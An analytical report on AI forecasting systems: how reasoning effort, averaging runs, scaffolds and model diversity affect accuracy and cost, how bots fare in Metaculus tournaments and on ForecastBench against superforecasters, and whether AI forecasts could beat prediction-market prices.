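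More effort doesn't even reliably improve the research that goes into a forecast. On FutureSearch's separate web research test of 169 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's score improved from 0.514 at low effort to 0.553 at high effort, while its cost per task rose from $0.24 to $0.53. GPT-5's score worsened from 0.496 to 0.481, while its cost rose by about half.

A good procedure can do some of the work that a buyer would otherwise pay for in effort. Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, built a scaffold called AuditForecast because they thought most agents simply read a lot, discuss it in prose and then attach a number. AuditForecast makes the agent start from a quantitative model, which gives a base probability. The agent then looks for relevant facts that the model leaves out and gives each one a multiplier. A program combines them:

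final odds = base odds × multiplier 1 × multiplier 2 × …

Suppose a formula based on past price movements gives a 40% chance that a share will end the month above $100. The base odds are 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. If the agent multiplies these odds by 1.5 for strong sales and by 0.8 for nervous investors, the final odds are 0.8 and the forecast is 44%. To avoid counting evidence twice, the agent must also check that the formula doesn't already include any of these facts and that no two of them are really the same fact.

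Cao and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 at low, medium and high effort on 90 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. An ordinary search-and-think agent became much less accurate at low effort, while AuditForecast's accuracy changed little and was higher at all three settings. AuditForecast also ran far fewer searches than the ordinary agent at medium and high effort. On 142 questions, it was cheaper and more accurate than three "deep research" agents, which browse at length and write long reports.

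Ninety questions is a small sample. If the scores varied as much as they did on BTF-3, a comparison of this size would have an uncertainty of about ±0.013, which is larger than most of the gaps between top systems. Many of the Polymarket questions in the wider study also asked whether a price would cross some threshold, which standard finance formulas can estimate, whereas no such formula exists for whether a government will fall. Still, the result suggests that a rival with a small budget and a good published method can match a buyer who only increases reasoning effort.

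*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of reasoning effort and model choice by testing 11 models on 400 population statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious. The models had to estimate uncertain numbers they couldn't look up, though they weren't forecasting. Claude Opus 4.5's typical error was about 23% of the true value at low, medium and high effort. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5's was about 90% at all three. GPT-5.2's fell from 71% at low effort to 39% at medium, then barely changed at high.

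Across all the models, Hobor and colleagues found no significant trend with effort. Some models declined more questions at low effort and may have answered only the easier ones, which makes the comparison less reliable. The models were also badly overconfident. Their 95% ranges contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, and more effort didn't significantly improve this. On these questions, a buyer would have gained far more by switching from Haiku to Opus than by paying for more thinking from either model.

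### Why averaging runs out

A buyer can pay for more runs instead of longer ones and average the results. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the hedge fund Bridgewater, in which several agents research each question separately. The team tested different numbers of agents on 1,610 questions from a prediction market. The Brier score fell sharply between one agent and five but only a little more between five and fifteen, and the team settled on ten.

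The curve has this shape because averaging removes only one kind of error. Suppose an event's true chance is p, and one system's independent runs scatter around an average forecast of m with variance v. The average of n runs has the same centre but a variance of only v/n, so its expected Brier score is

p(1 − p) + (m − p)² + v/n

As before, p(1 − p) comes from the event itself. The (m − p)² part is the error that all the runs share, perhaps because the model misunderstands the country in question or because the key fact isn't online. More runs don't change either part. They reduce only v/n, the random scatter between runs. Averaged over many questions, this becomes

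expected score = floor + V/n

where V is the average variance between runs. Ten runs remove 90% of V and a hundred remove 99%.

In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.1 with web search on 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, a regularly updated forecasting benchmark. One run scored 0.1517, and the average of ten runs scored 0.1417. These two scores are enough to estimate V and the floor, but the paper doesn't report the calculations that follow. The difference of 0.0100 equals 0.9V, so V is about 0.011 and the floor is about 0.1406. The costs below assume $1 a run, FutureSearch's rough price for a BTF-3 forecast.

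| Runs averaged | Cost per question | Brier score | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | 0.1517 | measured |
| 2 | $2 | 0.1461 | calculated |
| 5 | $5 | 0.1428 | calculated |
| 10 | $10 | 0.1417 | measured |
| 100 | $100 | 0.1407 | calculated |
| unlimited | unlimited | 0.1406 | calculated |

The first extra $9 improves the score by 0.010, and the next $90 improves it by only 0.001. In the mathematics example, these two increases in spending produced equal gains. When a buyer averages forecasts, each tenfold increase in spending adds only a tenth as much as the previous one. A rival who spends $10 a question will score within about 0.001 of a buyer with an unlimited budget, as long as both average runs of the same system.

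The exact numbers are uncertain because the one-run score would change slightly if the researchers ran it again. They also vary between systems. On 498 older questions from ForecastBench, a single AIA agent scored 0.1182 and the average of ten scored 0.1140. By the same calculation, going from 10 runs to 100 would improve AIA's score by only about 0.0004.

### Getting below the floor

The floor applies to averaging more runs of one system. A different system makes different mistakes, so adding it can also reduce the error those runs share. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) compared ways to use five forecasts per question. The strongest general models made very similar predictions, and the best combination split the five forecasts among Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and a model fine-tuned for forecasting.

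Two weaker models together can match a stronger one. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared 70 AI forecasters in 16 groups and looked for pairs of weaker models that could equal the best model in their group. In 11 groups, at least one pair did, and in the other five, a pair scored within 5% of the best model. Adding more models didn't consistently help. Each group had about 70 possible pairs, so a buyer would still need to know in advance which pair to use. But if firms can identify good pairs from past results, exclusive access to the best model is worth less than it seems.

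*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) tested whether models forecast better after reading each other's reasoning. Three models made separate forecasts on 202 questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus, read each other's arguments and then forecast again. When the three were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini Pro 2.5, and all had the same background information, their log loss fell by 0.020, or about 4%. Lower log loss is better, and the measure penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. When the group was three copies of one model, the second forecasts scored slightly worse than the first.

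It makes sense that copies of one model would gain little from each other, but the evidence is thin. The improvement had a p-value of 0.017, and Schneider and Schramm ran four such tests without correcting for multiple comparisons. A standard correction would put the result just outside the usual threshold for significance. A similar gain for different models with different background information was not significant on its own.

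The AIA system uses extra computing to investigate disagreements among its ten agents. A supervisor model reads their reasoning, searches for facts that would settle the disagreements, and replaces the average forecast only if it is highly confident in its new one. This scored 0.1125, compared with 0.1140 for the plain average. A supervisor that read the forecasts but couldn't search scored 0.1168, and one that had to choose the best of the ten scored 0.1191, both worse than the plain average. The 0.0015 gain from searching may be partly luck, because Alur and colleagues report a single-forecast score of 0.1182 in one comparison and 0.1199 in another, a slightly larger gap.

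Yuan and colleagues did get below the floor, with a score of 0.1375. For each question, their system also forecasts several related ones, such as whether a candidate will win by 1% and by 5%. A small model trained on questions that had already resolved then reads all the reasoning and adjusts the forecasts to make them consistent. This consistency doesn't seem to explain the improvement in accuracy, because the small model did almost as well when given ten runs on the same question instead of the related questions. An untrained GPT-5.1 in the same role did worse than a plain ten-run average. Most of the gain therefore probably came from training on past outcomes, which a firm pays for once rather than on every question. The trained system's lead over the ten-run average was not statistically significant (p = 0.21).

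One of the largest improvements required almost no extra compute. Alur and colleagues found that language models give forecasts too close to 50%, such as 60% where the evidence supports 85%. They correct for this by multiplying the logarithm of the odds by √3, which turns a forecast of 70% into 81% and one of 30% into 19%. This improved the ten-agent average's score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, a larger gain than adding the other nine agents had produced. But when Yuan and colleagues applied the same correction to single runs of their own forecaster, the score got 1.7% worse. A firm therefore has to test such a correction on its own past forecasts before relying on it.

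A market price is a forecast that anyone can look up for free and combine with others. On the 1,610 prediction-market questions, the AI system scored 0.126 and the price scored 0.111 (lower is better), so the system was clearly worse. Yet a weighted average of the two, with about a third of the weight on the AI, scored 0.106. A trader who combined them would have had an edge of about 0.005 over everyone who had only the price. The questions come from only 322 markets, each sampled on five dates, so the evidence is weaker than 1,610 independent questions would provide.

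## Metaculus tournaments: what winning entrants spend

Metaculus runs a series of tournaments called FutureEval in which AI bots forecast future events, so the answers can't be in a model's training data or search results. This removes the leakage problem of pastcasting, but nobody can rerun a season with a bigger budget.

The Spring 2026 tournament had 173 bots. Outside developers entered 111 of them and competed for $50,000 in prizes, and Metaculus ran the rest, mostly to compare models. There were 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Metaculus opened a new question every two hours, day and night, and closed it after 90 minutes, so the bots had to work unattended.

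Bots are ranked against each other with a peer score:

peer score = 100 × ln(bot's probability / other bots' typical probability)

Both probabilities are for the outcome that happened, and "typical" means the geometric mean. Suppose a bot gives an event an 80% chance and the others all give it 60%. If the event happens, the bot scores 100 × ln(0.8/0.6), or about 29 points. If it doesn't, the bot gave the right outcome 20% and the others gave it 40%, so the bot loses about 69 points. The scores on each question add up to zero. A peer score therefore measures how much better a bot forecasts than its rivals, and if every bot improved equally, no bot's score would change.

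Metaculus adds up each bot's scores over the season, so reliability matters. In spring, FutureSearch's bot had an average score good enough for the top five, but it answered only 51 questions and finished 41st.

### What bot makers reported spending

After each season, Metaculus asks developers how they built their bots. For the Fall 2025 tournament, 39 developers replied, including 29 prize winners, according to *FutureEval Forecasting Bot-Maker Survey* (grace_mclain, 2026). The winners' bots made about 28 calls to a language model per question, while the others made about 7 (p = 0.022). They usually divided these calls among research, forecasting, criticism and combining the results. The top 15 winners spent about $1.40 a question, or $420 over a season of 300 questions, compared with about $0.50 a question, or $150 a season, in the bottom half.

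The survey doesn't establish that spending an extra $270 leads to a better place, because it included only ten non-winners. Metaculus requires only prize winners to respond, so those ten may not be typical of the many others who won nothing.

Skill and commitment probably rise with spending too. Every respondent who had put in at least 80 hours won some money. A developer who works that hard is likely to pay for more model calls, but also to test the bot and read its logs. Metaculus' *FutureEval* reports that one developer lost roughly $500 in prize money to a single uncaught bug on a rare question format. If careful developers catch such bugs and also use more calls, some of the benefit of their care will look like a benefit of the calls in a survey.

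Several bot makers reported that making fewer forecasts per question to save money had backfired. This is closer to an experiment because each maker changed an existing bot, but they had no unchanged copy to compare it with.

Metaculus asked similar questions after the Spring 2026 tournament and compared the answers with the scores of 42 bots that had each forecast at least 100 questions. The correlation r runs from −1 to +1, and zero means no relationship.

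| Feature of the bot | Fall 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls per question | winners 28, others 7 (p = 0.022) | r = +0.20 (p = 0.209) |
| Cost per question | top 15 winners $1.40, bottom half $0.50 | r = +0.17 (p = 0.300) |
| Number of research sources | r = +0.42 | r = +0.19 (p = 0.230) |
| Limits on extreme forecasts | r = +0.48 among winners (p = 0.005) | r = −0.03 (p = 0.853) |
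| Careful use of base rates | r = +0.38 among winners (p = 0.032) | r = +0.02 (p = 0.907) |
| Hours of development | r = +0.08 | r = +0.32 (p = 0.039) |

In spring, success was still positively correlated with the number of calls and with cost, but weakly enough that chance could explain it. In the fall, there was stronger statistical evidence linking success to limits on extreme forecasts than to the number of calls, but the link with limits had disappeared by spring. The two surveys measured success somewhat differently, which may explain part of the change. Metaculus tested 33 features in spring, and none was significant after it corrected for the number of tests.

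Still, the spring survey doesn't show that spending is useless. With only 39 answers about cost, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.15 to +0.46. Developers deciding whether to pay for more calls would learn more from an experiment that varies only the amount of compute.

### The same bot with more reasoning

Metaculus's own bots come close to such an experiment. Each one searches the news, runs the same prompt of about 30 lines five times and combines the five forecasts. In spring, Metaculus ran eight models with both standard and extra reasoning, and all eight scored higher with extra reasoning. If extra reasoning made no difference and the eight comparisons were independent, the chance of this would be 1 in 256, but they aren't fully independent because all the bots answered the same questions.

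The gain from more reasoning varied among Metaculus's own bots. GPT-5.1 averaged 4.6 points a question without high reasoning and 11.3 with it, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 6.2 to 8.9 and GPT-5.2 from 6.5 to 8.6. This is the best evidence from the tournaments that test-time compute improves live forecasts. But GPT-5.1 with high reasoning, the best of these bots, came only 18th in the full tournament, so 17 outside entries had some advantage that a simple bot with more reasoning lacked.

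A year earlier, in the tournament for the first quarter of 2025, a simple bot with an expensive model won. Metaculus's own bot took first place using OpenAI's o1, which most entrants had avoided because of its cost, Wilson and Bash reported in Metaculus's analysis. They concluded that the model mattered most and that clever prompts and extra software added only a little. Some developers may have placed lower because they tried to save money.

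That opportunity did not last long. By the fall, 34 of the 39 makers surveyed were using a frontier model, one of the best available. In spring, using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast correlated most strongly with a high score (r = +0.42, though not significant after correction), and any developer could pay to use that model.

### What good scaffolding is worth

When most entrants use similar models, the scaffold can make more of the difference. In the Fall 2025 tournament, the top five scaffolded bots beat the corresponding simple bot by 5 to 11 peer-score points a question. New frontier models were improving the simple bots by about 0.9 points a month. Dividing the middle of the first range by the second figure gives

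8 points ÷ 0.9 points a month ≈ 9 months

The full range is about six to twelve months. This estimate is probably a little high because it is based on the top five finishers, who in any tournament have usually been lucky as well as good. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, November 2026) put general-purpose models only about six months behind specialised forecasters.

Metaculus's simple bots have also slipped down the rankings. The best of them came 2nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, 14th of 134 in the fall and 18th of 173 in spring. The drop from fall to spring may only reflect a bigger field, since both ranks are just outside the top tenth. Metaculus attributes the decline to better scaffolding on competing bots, but outside bot makers could also switch to newer models during the season, while Metaculus left its bots unchanged. Nine of the ten best-placed outside makers who answered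 the spring survey used GPT-5.4, which was newer than the GPT-5.1 in the best simple bot.

Building a good scaffold doesn't require a large company. In the fall, some of the top ten bots took less than 40 hours to build, while others took more than four months of full-time work. Across all respondents, development time had almost no correlation with score (r = 0.08). The correlation was higher in spring, so time may help somewhat. Hobbyists have regularly reached the top five, and in spring seven of the top ten makers were hobbyists, including two of the top three.

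The spring winner, GreeneiBot2, runs several commercial search services in parallel, takes screenshots of the web pages that will be used to settle each question, and combines several forecasts, according to its maker. The maker hasn't published the code, but a rival could subscribe to the same services. Metaculus reported that the bot that won in the second quarter of 2025 was open source. Nostreambot, which came 11th in spring, is also open source, so a competitor can download it and pay only for the models and searches it uses.

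A bot that stays the same soon falls behind. Metaculus's GPT-4o bot came 4th in the third quarter of 2024, 17th in the next quarter, and 44th, second to last, in the first quarter of 2025. A nine-month lead from scaffolding might last longer if the owner can move the scaffold to each new model, but they have to keep working on it while competitors copy published scaffolds.

### Catching up with the Pros

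Metaculus also compares the bots with its Pro forecasters, whom it selects for their record on the site. In spring, ten Pros answered 99 of the tournament's questions. They had three days for each question and could discuss it and see one another's forecasts, which Metaculus hid from the bots. Metaculus then compared the Pros' combined forecasts with those of ten leading bots. To avoid favouring lucky bots, it chose the ten by their scores on questions the Pros hadn't answered.

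A head-to-head score applies the peer score formula to just the two teams. A negative score means the Pros did better. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and the Pros forecast exactly that. A bot team that forecasts 39% will average about −20, while one that forecasts 67% will average about −0.2.

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
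| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 (calculated from the p-value) |

The bots showed no sign of catching up in the first four seasons. Then most of the gap closed between mid-2025 and spring 2026. Models and scaffolds both improved in that period, but the results don't include what each team spent, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from using more compute per question.

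The Summer 2026 gap was far too small to distinguish from luck. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives a p-value of 0.935, which means that two equally good teams would usually finish further apart. Either team could still be several points better than the other. The change since spring was also not significant (p = 0.784).

In spring the Pros scored higher on 64% of the questions, but this is weaker evidence for them than it looks. If one team forecasts 70%, another forecasts 60% and the true chance is 65%, the more confident team scores higher 65% of the time, even though both are equally far from the truth. When the event doesn't happen, the more confident team loses by a larger margin. The bots often won by larger margins than the Pros did, which is why the average scores were so close.

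In summer, four of the ten Pros still beat every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places on a combined leaderboard, down from nine in spring. A client who hired one of those four would have done better than with any bot, but would have had to choose the right Pro before the season started. Luck also decides some places on a leaderboard with ten Pros and many bots.

Wilson found that combining all 274 summer bots gave a score of −12.08, far worse than the top ten's −0.26. Averaging many runs of one system stops helping because the runs share the same errors, but adding the other summer bots lowered the score because most were much weaker than the best ten. In spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51 and teams of two to ten scored around −2, so much of the benefit came from adding a second good bot. A buyer needs past results to choose which bots to combine, and Metaculus publishes them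 on a public leaderboard.

### The Metaculus Cup

In the Metaculus Cup, people and bots compete on the same weekly batches of topical questions. The prizes are small, at $5,000 for the Fall 2026 season (Metaculus, 2026). Astral Codex Ten reported that people took the top two places in the Spring 2026 Cup, which had about fifty questions, and an AI system from Preseen came third.

A simpler bot in the same Cup, one of Metaculus's own running Claude Sonnet 4.5 with high reasoning, came 33rd of 1,130 entrants, in the top 3%. Many entrants answer only a few questions, however. Among the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, the bot also came 33rd, which is below the middle.

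On 20 August, with the summer Cup still running, a bot called laertes was first and AI systems held five of the top ten places, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). AI systems finished first and second, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026), and none had won the Cup before.

In August, de Neufville, who works with Preseen, had described such placings as more like exhibition results than strict head-to-head contests. Fifty questions is too few to separate the leaders. In the spring bot tournament, the top ten bots' average scores were within 6 points of each other, with 95% intervals about 8.5 points wide, based on up to 297 questions each. With 50 questions, the intervals would be roughly 20 points wide. The Cup result is more convincing alongside the near tie with the Pros and a result from a separate benchmark. The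 Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced in July that models had probably matched superforecasters there.

### Competing for a dollar or two a question

The spring results suggest that money does not buy an exclusive lead on questions like these, because the companies did not finish clearly ahead of the hobbyists. Hobbyists' bots came first and third, Preseen's two bots came second and fifth, and the bot from Mantic, another forecasting company, came fourth. The top ten were too close together for Metaculus to say which was best. The winners' survey answers from the fall suggest that a competitive entry costs a dollar or two a question. At that price, a small firm can get forecasts about as good as a large one's on public questions that resolve within a few months, provided it has someone who can build or adapt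 a bot.

The tournaments provide much less evidence about what a very large budget could do. A developer who spent $100 a question in spring would have paid $29,700 for the season, more than half the prize pool, so few entrants had a reason to try. A company might still spend that much for publicity or to test whether the extra computing improves forecasts. It could run the test for about $30,000 by entering the same bot twice, with a budget of $1 a question for one copy and $100 for the other. Preseen already enters two bots.

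## ForecastBench and prediction markets: can AI forecasters beat the price?

A bot that beats the other entrants in a tournament may still lose money as a trader, because a trader has to beat the market price. On a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 60 cents implies a probability of roughly 60%. Two of the largest prediction markets are Polymarket and Kalshi, a regulated US exchange.

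The price already reflects much of what other traders know. A trader who has studied the polls or has a $5 AI forecast buys when the price looks too low, which pushes it up. A trader whose AI system repeats the same research will mostly get a forecast close to the price. Kalshi's own researchers found that its prices had a Brier score of around 0.09 three months before a market closed and 0.02 just before, according to Semafor's *Kalshi banks on its predictions’ accuracy*. A perfect Brier score is 0, so no forecaster could have improved on those last prices by more than 0.02.

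### Why prices leave some profit

The economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that a price can't keep reflecting everything traders can find out if research costs money. If it did, a trader who did no research could learn everything from the price and do just as well as one who had paid for research, so nobody would pay. But if nobody did any research, the price would contain none of it, and the first person to pay could make a profit, so that situation couldn't last either.

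Grossman and Stiglitz's way out was to add noise. Some trading has nothing to do with what a contract is worth, such as a fan's bet on his own team. When the price rises, an outsider can't tell whether informed traders or fans were buying, so the price gives away only part of what the informed traders know. As more traders pay for research, the price reveals more and the advantage of paying shrinks, until the gain from being informed just covers its cost. In their model, this happens when

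(variance left after seeing the price) / (variance left after doing the research) = e^(2ac)

where c is the cost of the research and a measures how much traders dislike risk. If research is expensive, the price can remain a poor guide. As the cost falls towards zero, the ratio falls towards 1, and the price becomes almost as informative as the research itself.

Cheap AI forecasts should be very profitable for whoever has them first, but not once everyone does. Suppose casual bettors lose $1,000 in a market to informed traders, who share it equally. If a good forecast costs $100, ten informed traders can break even. If only one of them can get the forecast for $1, that trader clears $99 in every such market until the others catch up. Once everyone can get it for $1, up to a thousand traders can break even, each receiving just enough to cover the forecast. In practice, their trades would also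 correct the price sooner, so the bettors would lose less than $1,000.

### Turning accuracy into profit

Suppose an event has a 55% chance of happening, and a contract that pays $1 if it does costs 50 cents. A buyer gains 5 cents on average, or 10% of the stake. The expected Brier gain from forecasting 55% instead of 50% is only (0.55 − 0.50)² = 0.0025, so a difference in Brier score that looks negligible on a leaderboard can be worth a lot to a trader. *Foresight Arena* (2026), which describes a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, puts the possible Brier gain over the price of a busy market at 0.01 to 0.03 and calls it "intrinsically small". But for a perfect forecaster to gain even 0.01, prices would typically have to be off by 10 cents.

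A forecaster can profit from buying a single contract without being more accurate than the market. If she says 70% in this example, she is off by 15 points, while the price is off by only 5, yet she buys and makes 5 cents on average. If she bets heavily, she will keep buying at 56 and 60 cents and lose money on those purchases on average, because the contract is worth only 55.

Large orders also push up the price, because the cheapest sellers sell first. Suppose that every 1,000 contracts a trader buys raise the price by 1 cent, and that the exchange charges a fee of 1 cent per contract. A trader who correctly believes that the chance is 55% can then expect the following:

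| Contracts bought | Average price paid | Profit per contract after the fee | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50.05 cents | 3.95 cents | $3.95 |
| 1,000 | 50.5 cents | 3.5 cents | $35 |
| 2,000 | 51 cents | 3 cents | $60 |
| 4,000 | 52 cents | 2 cents | $80 |
| 6,000 | 53 cents | 1 cent | $60 |
| 8,000 | 54 cents | 0 cents | $0 |

The trader can make at most $80, by spending about $2,100, so another million dollars to bet would not help. Without the fee, the maximum would be $125, on 5,000 contracts.

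That $125 follows from a simple rule. If there are no fees and a trader buys until the price equals her forecast, then

expected profit = Brier gain over the price / (2 × price rise per contract)

Here that is 0.0025 / (2 × $0.00001), or $125. The rule also works for wrong forecasts. The forecaster who says 70% scores 0.02 worse than the price, and if she buys up to 70 cents she loses $1,000 on average. The Brier score therefore predicts profit well for traders who bet as much as their forecasts justify, but poorly for traders who make small bets.

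The rule also gives a rough value for extra compute. In the earlier example of averaging repeated runs, spending an extra $9 per question improved the Brier score by 0.010, and spending another $90 improved it by a further 0.001. For a trader whose forecasts already match the price, the first improvement would be worth up to $500 in a market like this one, far more than it cost. The second would be worth at most $50, so the trader would lose at least $40 on it.

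Many trades are much smaller, and the median trade on Kalshi is for 40 contracts, according to *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026). With an edge of 5 cents per contract, a trade of that size earns $2 on average before fees, while a single high-effort forecast from FutureSearch costs $2 to $5. In the subjects that both exchanges cover well, the typical Polymarket market has roughly eight times the volume of the typical Kalshi market, so a trader with a good forecast can place a bigger bet there.

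### Parity with superforecasters

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably matched superforecasters, based on results from ForecastBench, its own benchmark. Half of the questions in each round are about data series such as share prices. The other half, called market questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The best AI system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for evidence and combines forecasts from several models.

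The institute tested whether each leading system's accuracy differed from the superforecasters'. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI systems, and 0.14 for a Google DeepMind system. These results are compatible with parity but don't prove it, especially since only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved.

The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, on different questions from those the AI systems answered in 2026. ForecastBench adjusts scores for question difficulty so that the two groups can be compared. The institute acknowledged that this extrapolation becomes less reliable over time, and that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

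Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, published *Not So Fast* later that month. It objected that the benchmark compares AI systems that keep improving with people who forecast once, two years earlier, and worked largely alone. Superforecasters normally discuss their forecasts and update them. It also complained that some of the market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really about data. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one forecaster argued that with so many AI systems entering, one will eventually pass the human score by chance.

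The objection about the old human baseline is fair. In July the institute announced that it would address this with a new superforecaster round in autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December, and Alexander was still citing the announcement on 19 November. The best substitute is the summer tournament that Wilson analysed, in which bots nearly tied with Metaculus's current Pros. That result makes rough parity more believable, although Metaculus asked different questions.

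The published scores are also easy to misread because they can change after the forecasts are made. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters led the nearest AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8 (higher is better). By August, they trailed Cassi's system by 75.6 to 76.6. The superforecasters' 2024 forecasts hadn't changed, but their score fell because ForecastBench rescales it using the difficulty of all its market questions, and the newer questions were harder.

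### Comparing ForecastBench entries with the price

ForecastBench shows the market price to its human forecasters and many of the AI models. Good Judgment noted that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. A model can therefore score well by copying the price or barely changing it, but such forecasts would be useless to a trader.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) checked which entries improved on the market price. For each of 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions, it compared the entry's Brier score with the price's score on the same questions, then resampled the questions 2,000 times to see how much of the difference could be luck. After correction for the number of tests, 442 entries were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better.

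The correction matters because, with 527 entries, some will look good by luck. About 90 might have been exactly as accurate as the price, and chance alone would make about two of those look significantly better. The two that did were Cassi's system, which beat the price by 0.022 (p = 0.004), and the superforecasters' median forecast, which beat it by 0.017 (p = 0.017).

Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi's system should be tested without the correction, because other people had singled them out beforehand. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's human comparison since 2024. It is less convincing for Cassi's system, which the institute had singled out because it already led the leaderboard, probably on many of the same questions. If its lead of 0.022 were real and carried over to markets like the one in the table, it would be worth about $1,100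 a market before fees.

The comparison is also a little tougher than Dominus suggests. Dominus describes the 442 entries as worse than the price they were shown, but ForecastBench's scoring uses the price from ten days later, when the forecasts were due. The later price is more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 compared with 0.084 for the earlier one. It is also the right comparison for a trader, who has to beat the current price. Even against the earlier price, 75% of the entries on the public leaderboard did no better than someone who had copied it.

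The institute's test can show whether an AI system is about as accurate as the 2024 superforecasters, but not whether either is more accurate than the market. Dominus's test measures that, but not whether anyone could have made money. Of the four platforms that supply the market questions, only Polymarket lets people bet real money. A forecaster who is less accurate than the price on average might also profit by betting only on some questions. And a trader can combine a less accurate forecast with the price to get one that is more accurate than the price alone, as happened with the Bridgewater system in the controlled experiments.

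ForecastBench also runs its own basic models twice on the same questions, once with the market price in the prompt and once without. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50, the models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price unchanged would have scored higher, at 70.9.

### Where the price is weakest

Lee, Mostafa and Shastri looked for the markets and moments where AI does best. Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026), in *TimeSeek*, had ten models forecast 150 Kalshi markets at five points between opening and closing, without showing them the price. They measured each model's skill against the market:

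skill = 1 − (model's Brier score / price's Brier score)

A score of zero means the model tied the market price, and +0.10 means its Brier score was 10% lower than the market's. With web search, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored +0.167 just after the markets opened and −0.829 just before they closed. Four of the ten models beat the opening prices, and none beat the closing prices. Claude did well when the price was between 40 and 60 cents (+0.301) and badly when it was below 10 or above 90 cents (−0.692).

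Claude's disagreements with the market followed the same pattern. When its forecast differed from the price by more than 20 points and the price was near 50 cents, Claude was on the right side 81% of the time. When the price was close to $0 or $1, it was right only 20% of the time. A trader could use this to decide which forecasts to ignore, but the samples were small (68 and 81 forecasts), and Lee and colleagues reported no confidence intervals.

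More research didn't reliably help Claude beat the price. Its skill was highest when it ran four to seven searches (+0.109) and negative when it ran 13 or more (−0.115). Claude probably searched more on harder questions, so this doesn't show that the extra searches hurt its forecasts. Averaging Claude with a second model helped a little, but no pair of models beat the market overall.

Election markets show a similar weakness when they are new and thinly traded. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) calculated how much traders would have made by following various statistical models in the 2024 US elections. No model would have made money against Kalshi's prices in the presidential contests, where people traded more than $200 million. The only clear win was in individual House district races, where the contracts were six days old and had attracted less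 than 0.1% of the money traded on Kalshi's election contracts. A forecaster with an edge there could not have bet much before moving the price.

In the busiest markets, an AI forecaster may just follow the price. In July the *Financial Times* compared forecasts of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024 from an AI system, the market and superforecasters. According to Good Judgment, the AI system was about as accurate as the market, and its explanations listed market prices as a main source. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters gave a cut a 100% chance, while the market price implied a chance in the low 90s and the AI system's forecast fell below 90% for a time. A buyer who agreed with the superforecasters and paid 92 cents a contract would have made 8 cents on each.

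*Kalshi maintains a ‘perfect forecast record’ in predicting Fed rate decisions* (Angelo, 2026) reports on a study that found Kalshi's record to be perfect. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* cites an earlier *Financial Times* finding that superforecasters were 30% more accurate than futures markets in 2024 and 2025. These findings need not conflict, because a market can favour the right outcome every time and still price it too low. But the Fed normally makes only eight rate decisions a year, so one or two surprises could change the ranking.

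### Betting on the forecasts

Prophet Arena, a live benchmark built on Kalshi's markets, calculates what traders would have earned by following AI forecasts. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) gave each model the same news and current prices for 1,367 events and simulated betting $1 on every market. GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.184, compared with 0.187 for the price, a difference well within the margin of error. Its bets returned 94 cents per dollar, compared with 90 cents for bets based on the price itself. None of the five models they highlighted broke even.

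A model can have a better Brier score than the market and still lose money because $1 buys far more contracts when they are cheap. Suppose a contract costs 2 cents, the true chance is 1%, and the model's forecast is 3%. A trader who follows the model and spends $1 gets 50 contracts, which return 50 cents on average. In a second market, the price is 50 cents and the true chance and the model's forecast are both 55%, so $1 returns $1.10 on average. Over the two markets, the model's Brier score is better than the price's by 0.0011, but the trader gets back only 80 cents per dollar.

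FutureSearch's *From Forecasts to a Portfolio* describes a program that considers only Kalshi markets where the forecast differs from the price by at least 2%. The program also checks how many contracts are on sale at each price. But FutureSearch placed no real trades.

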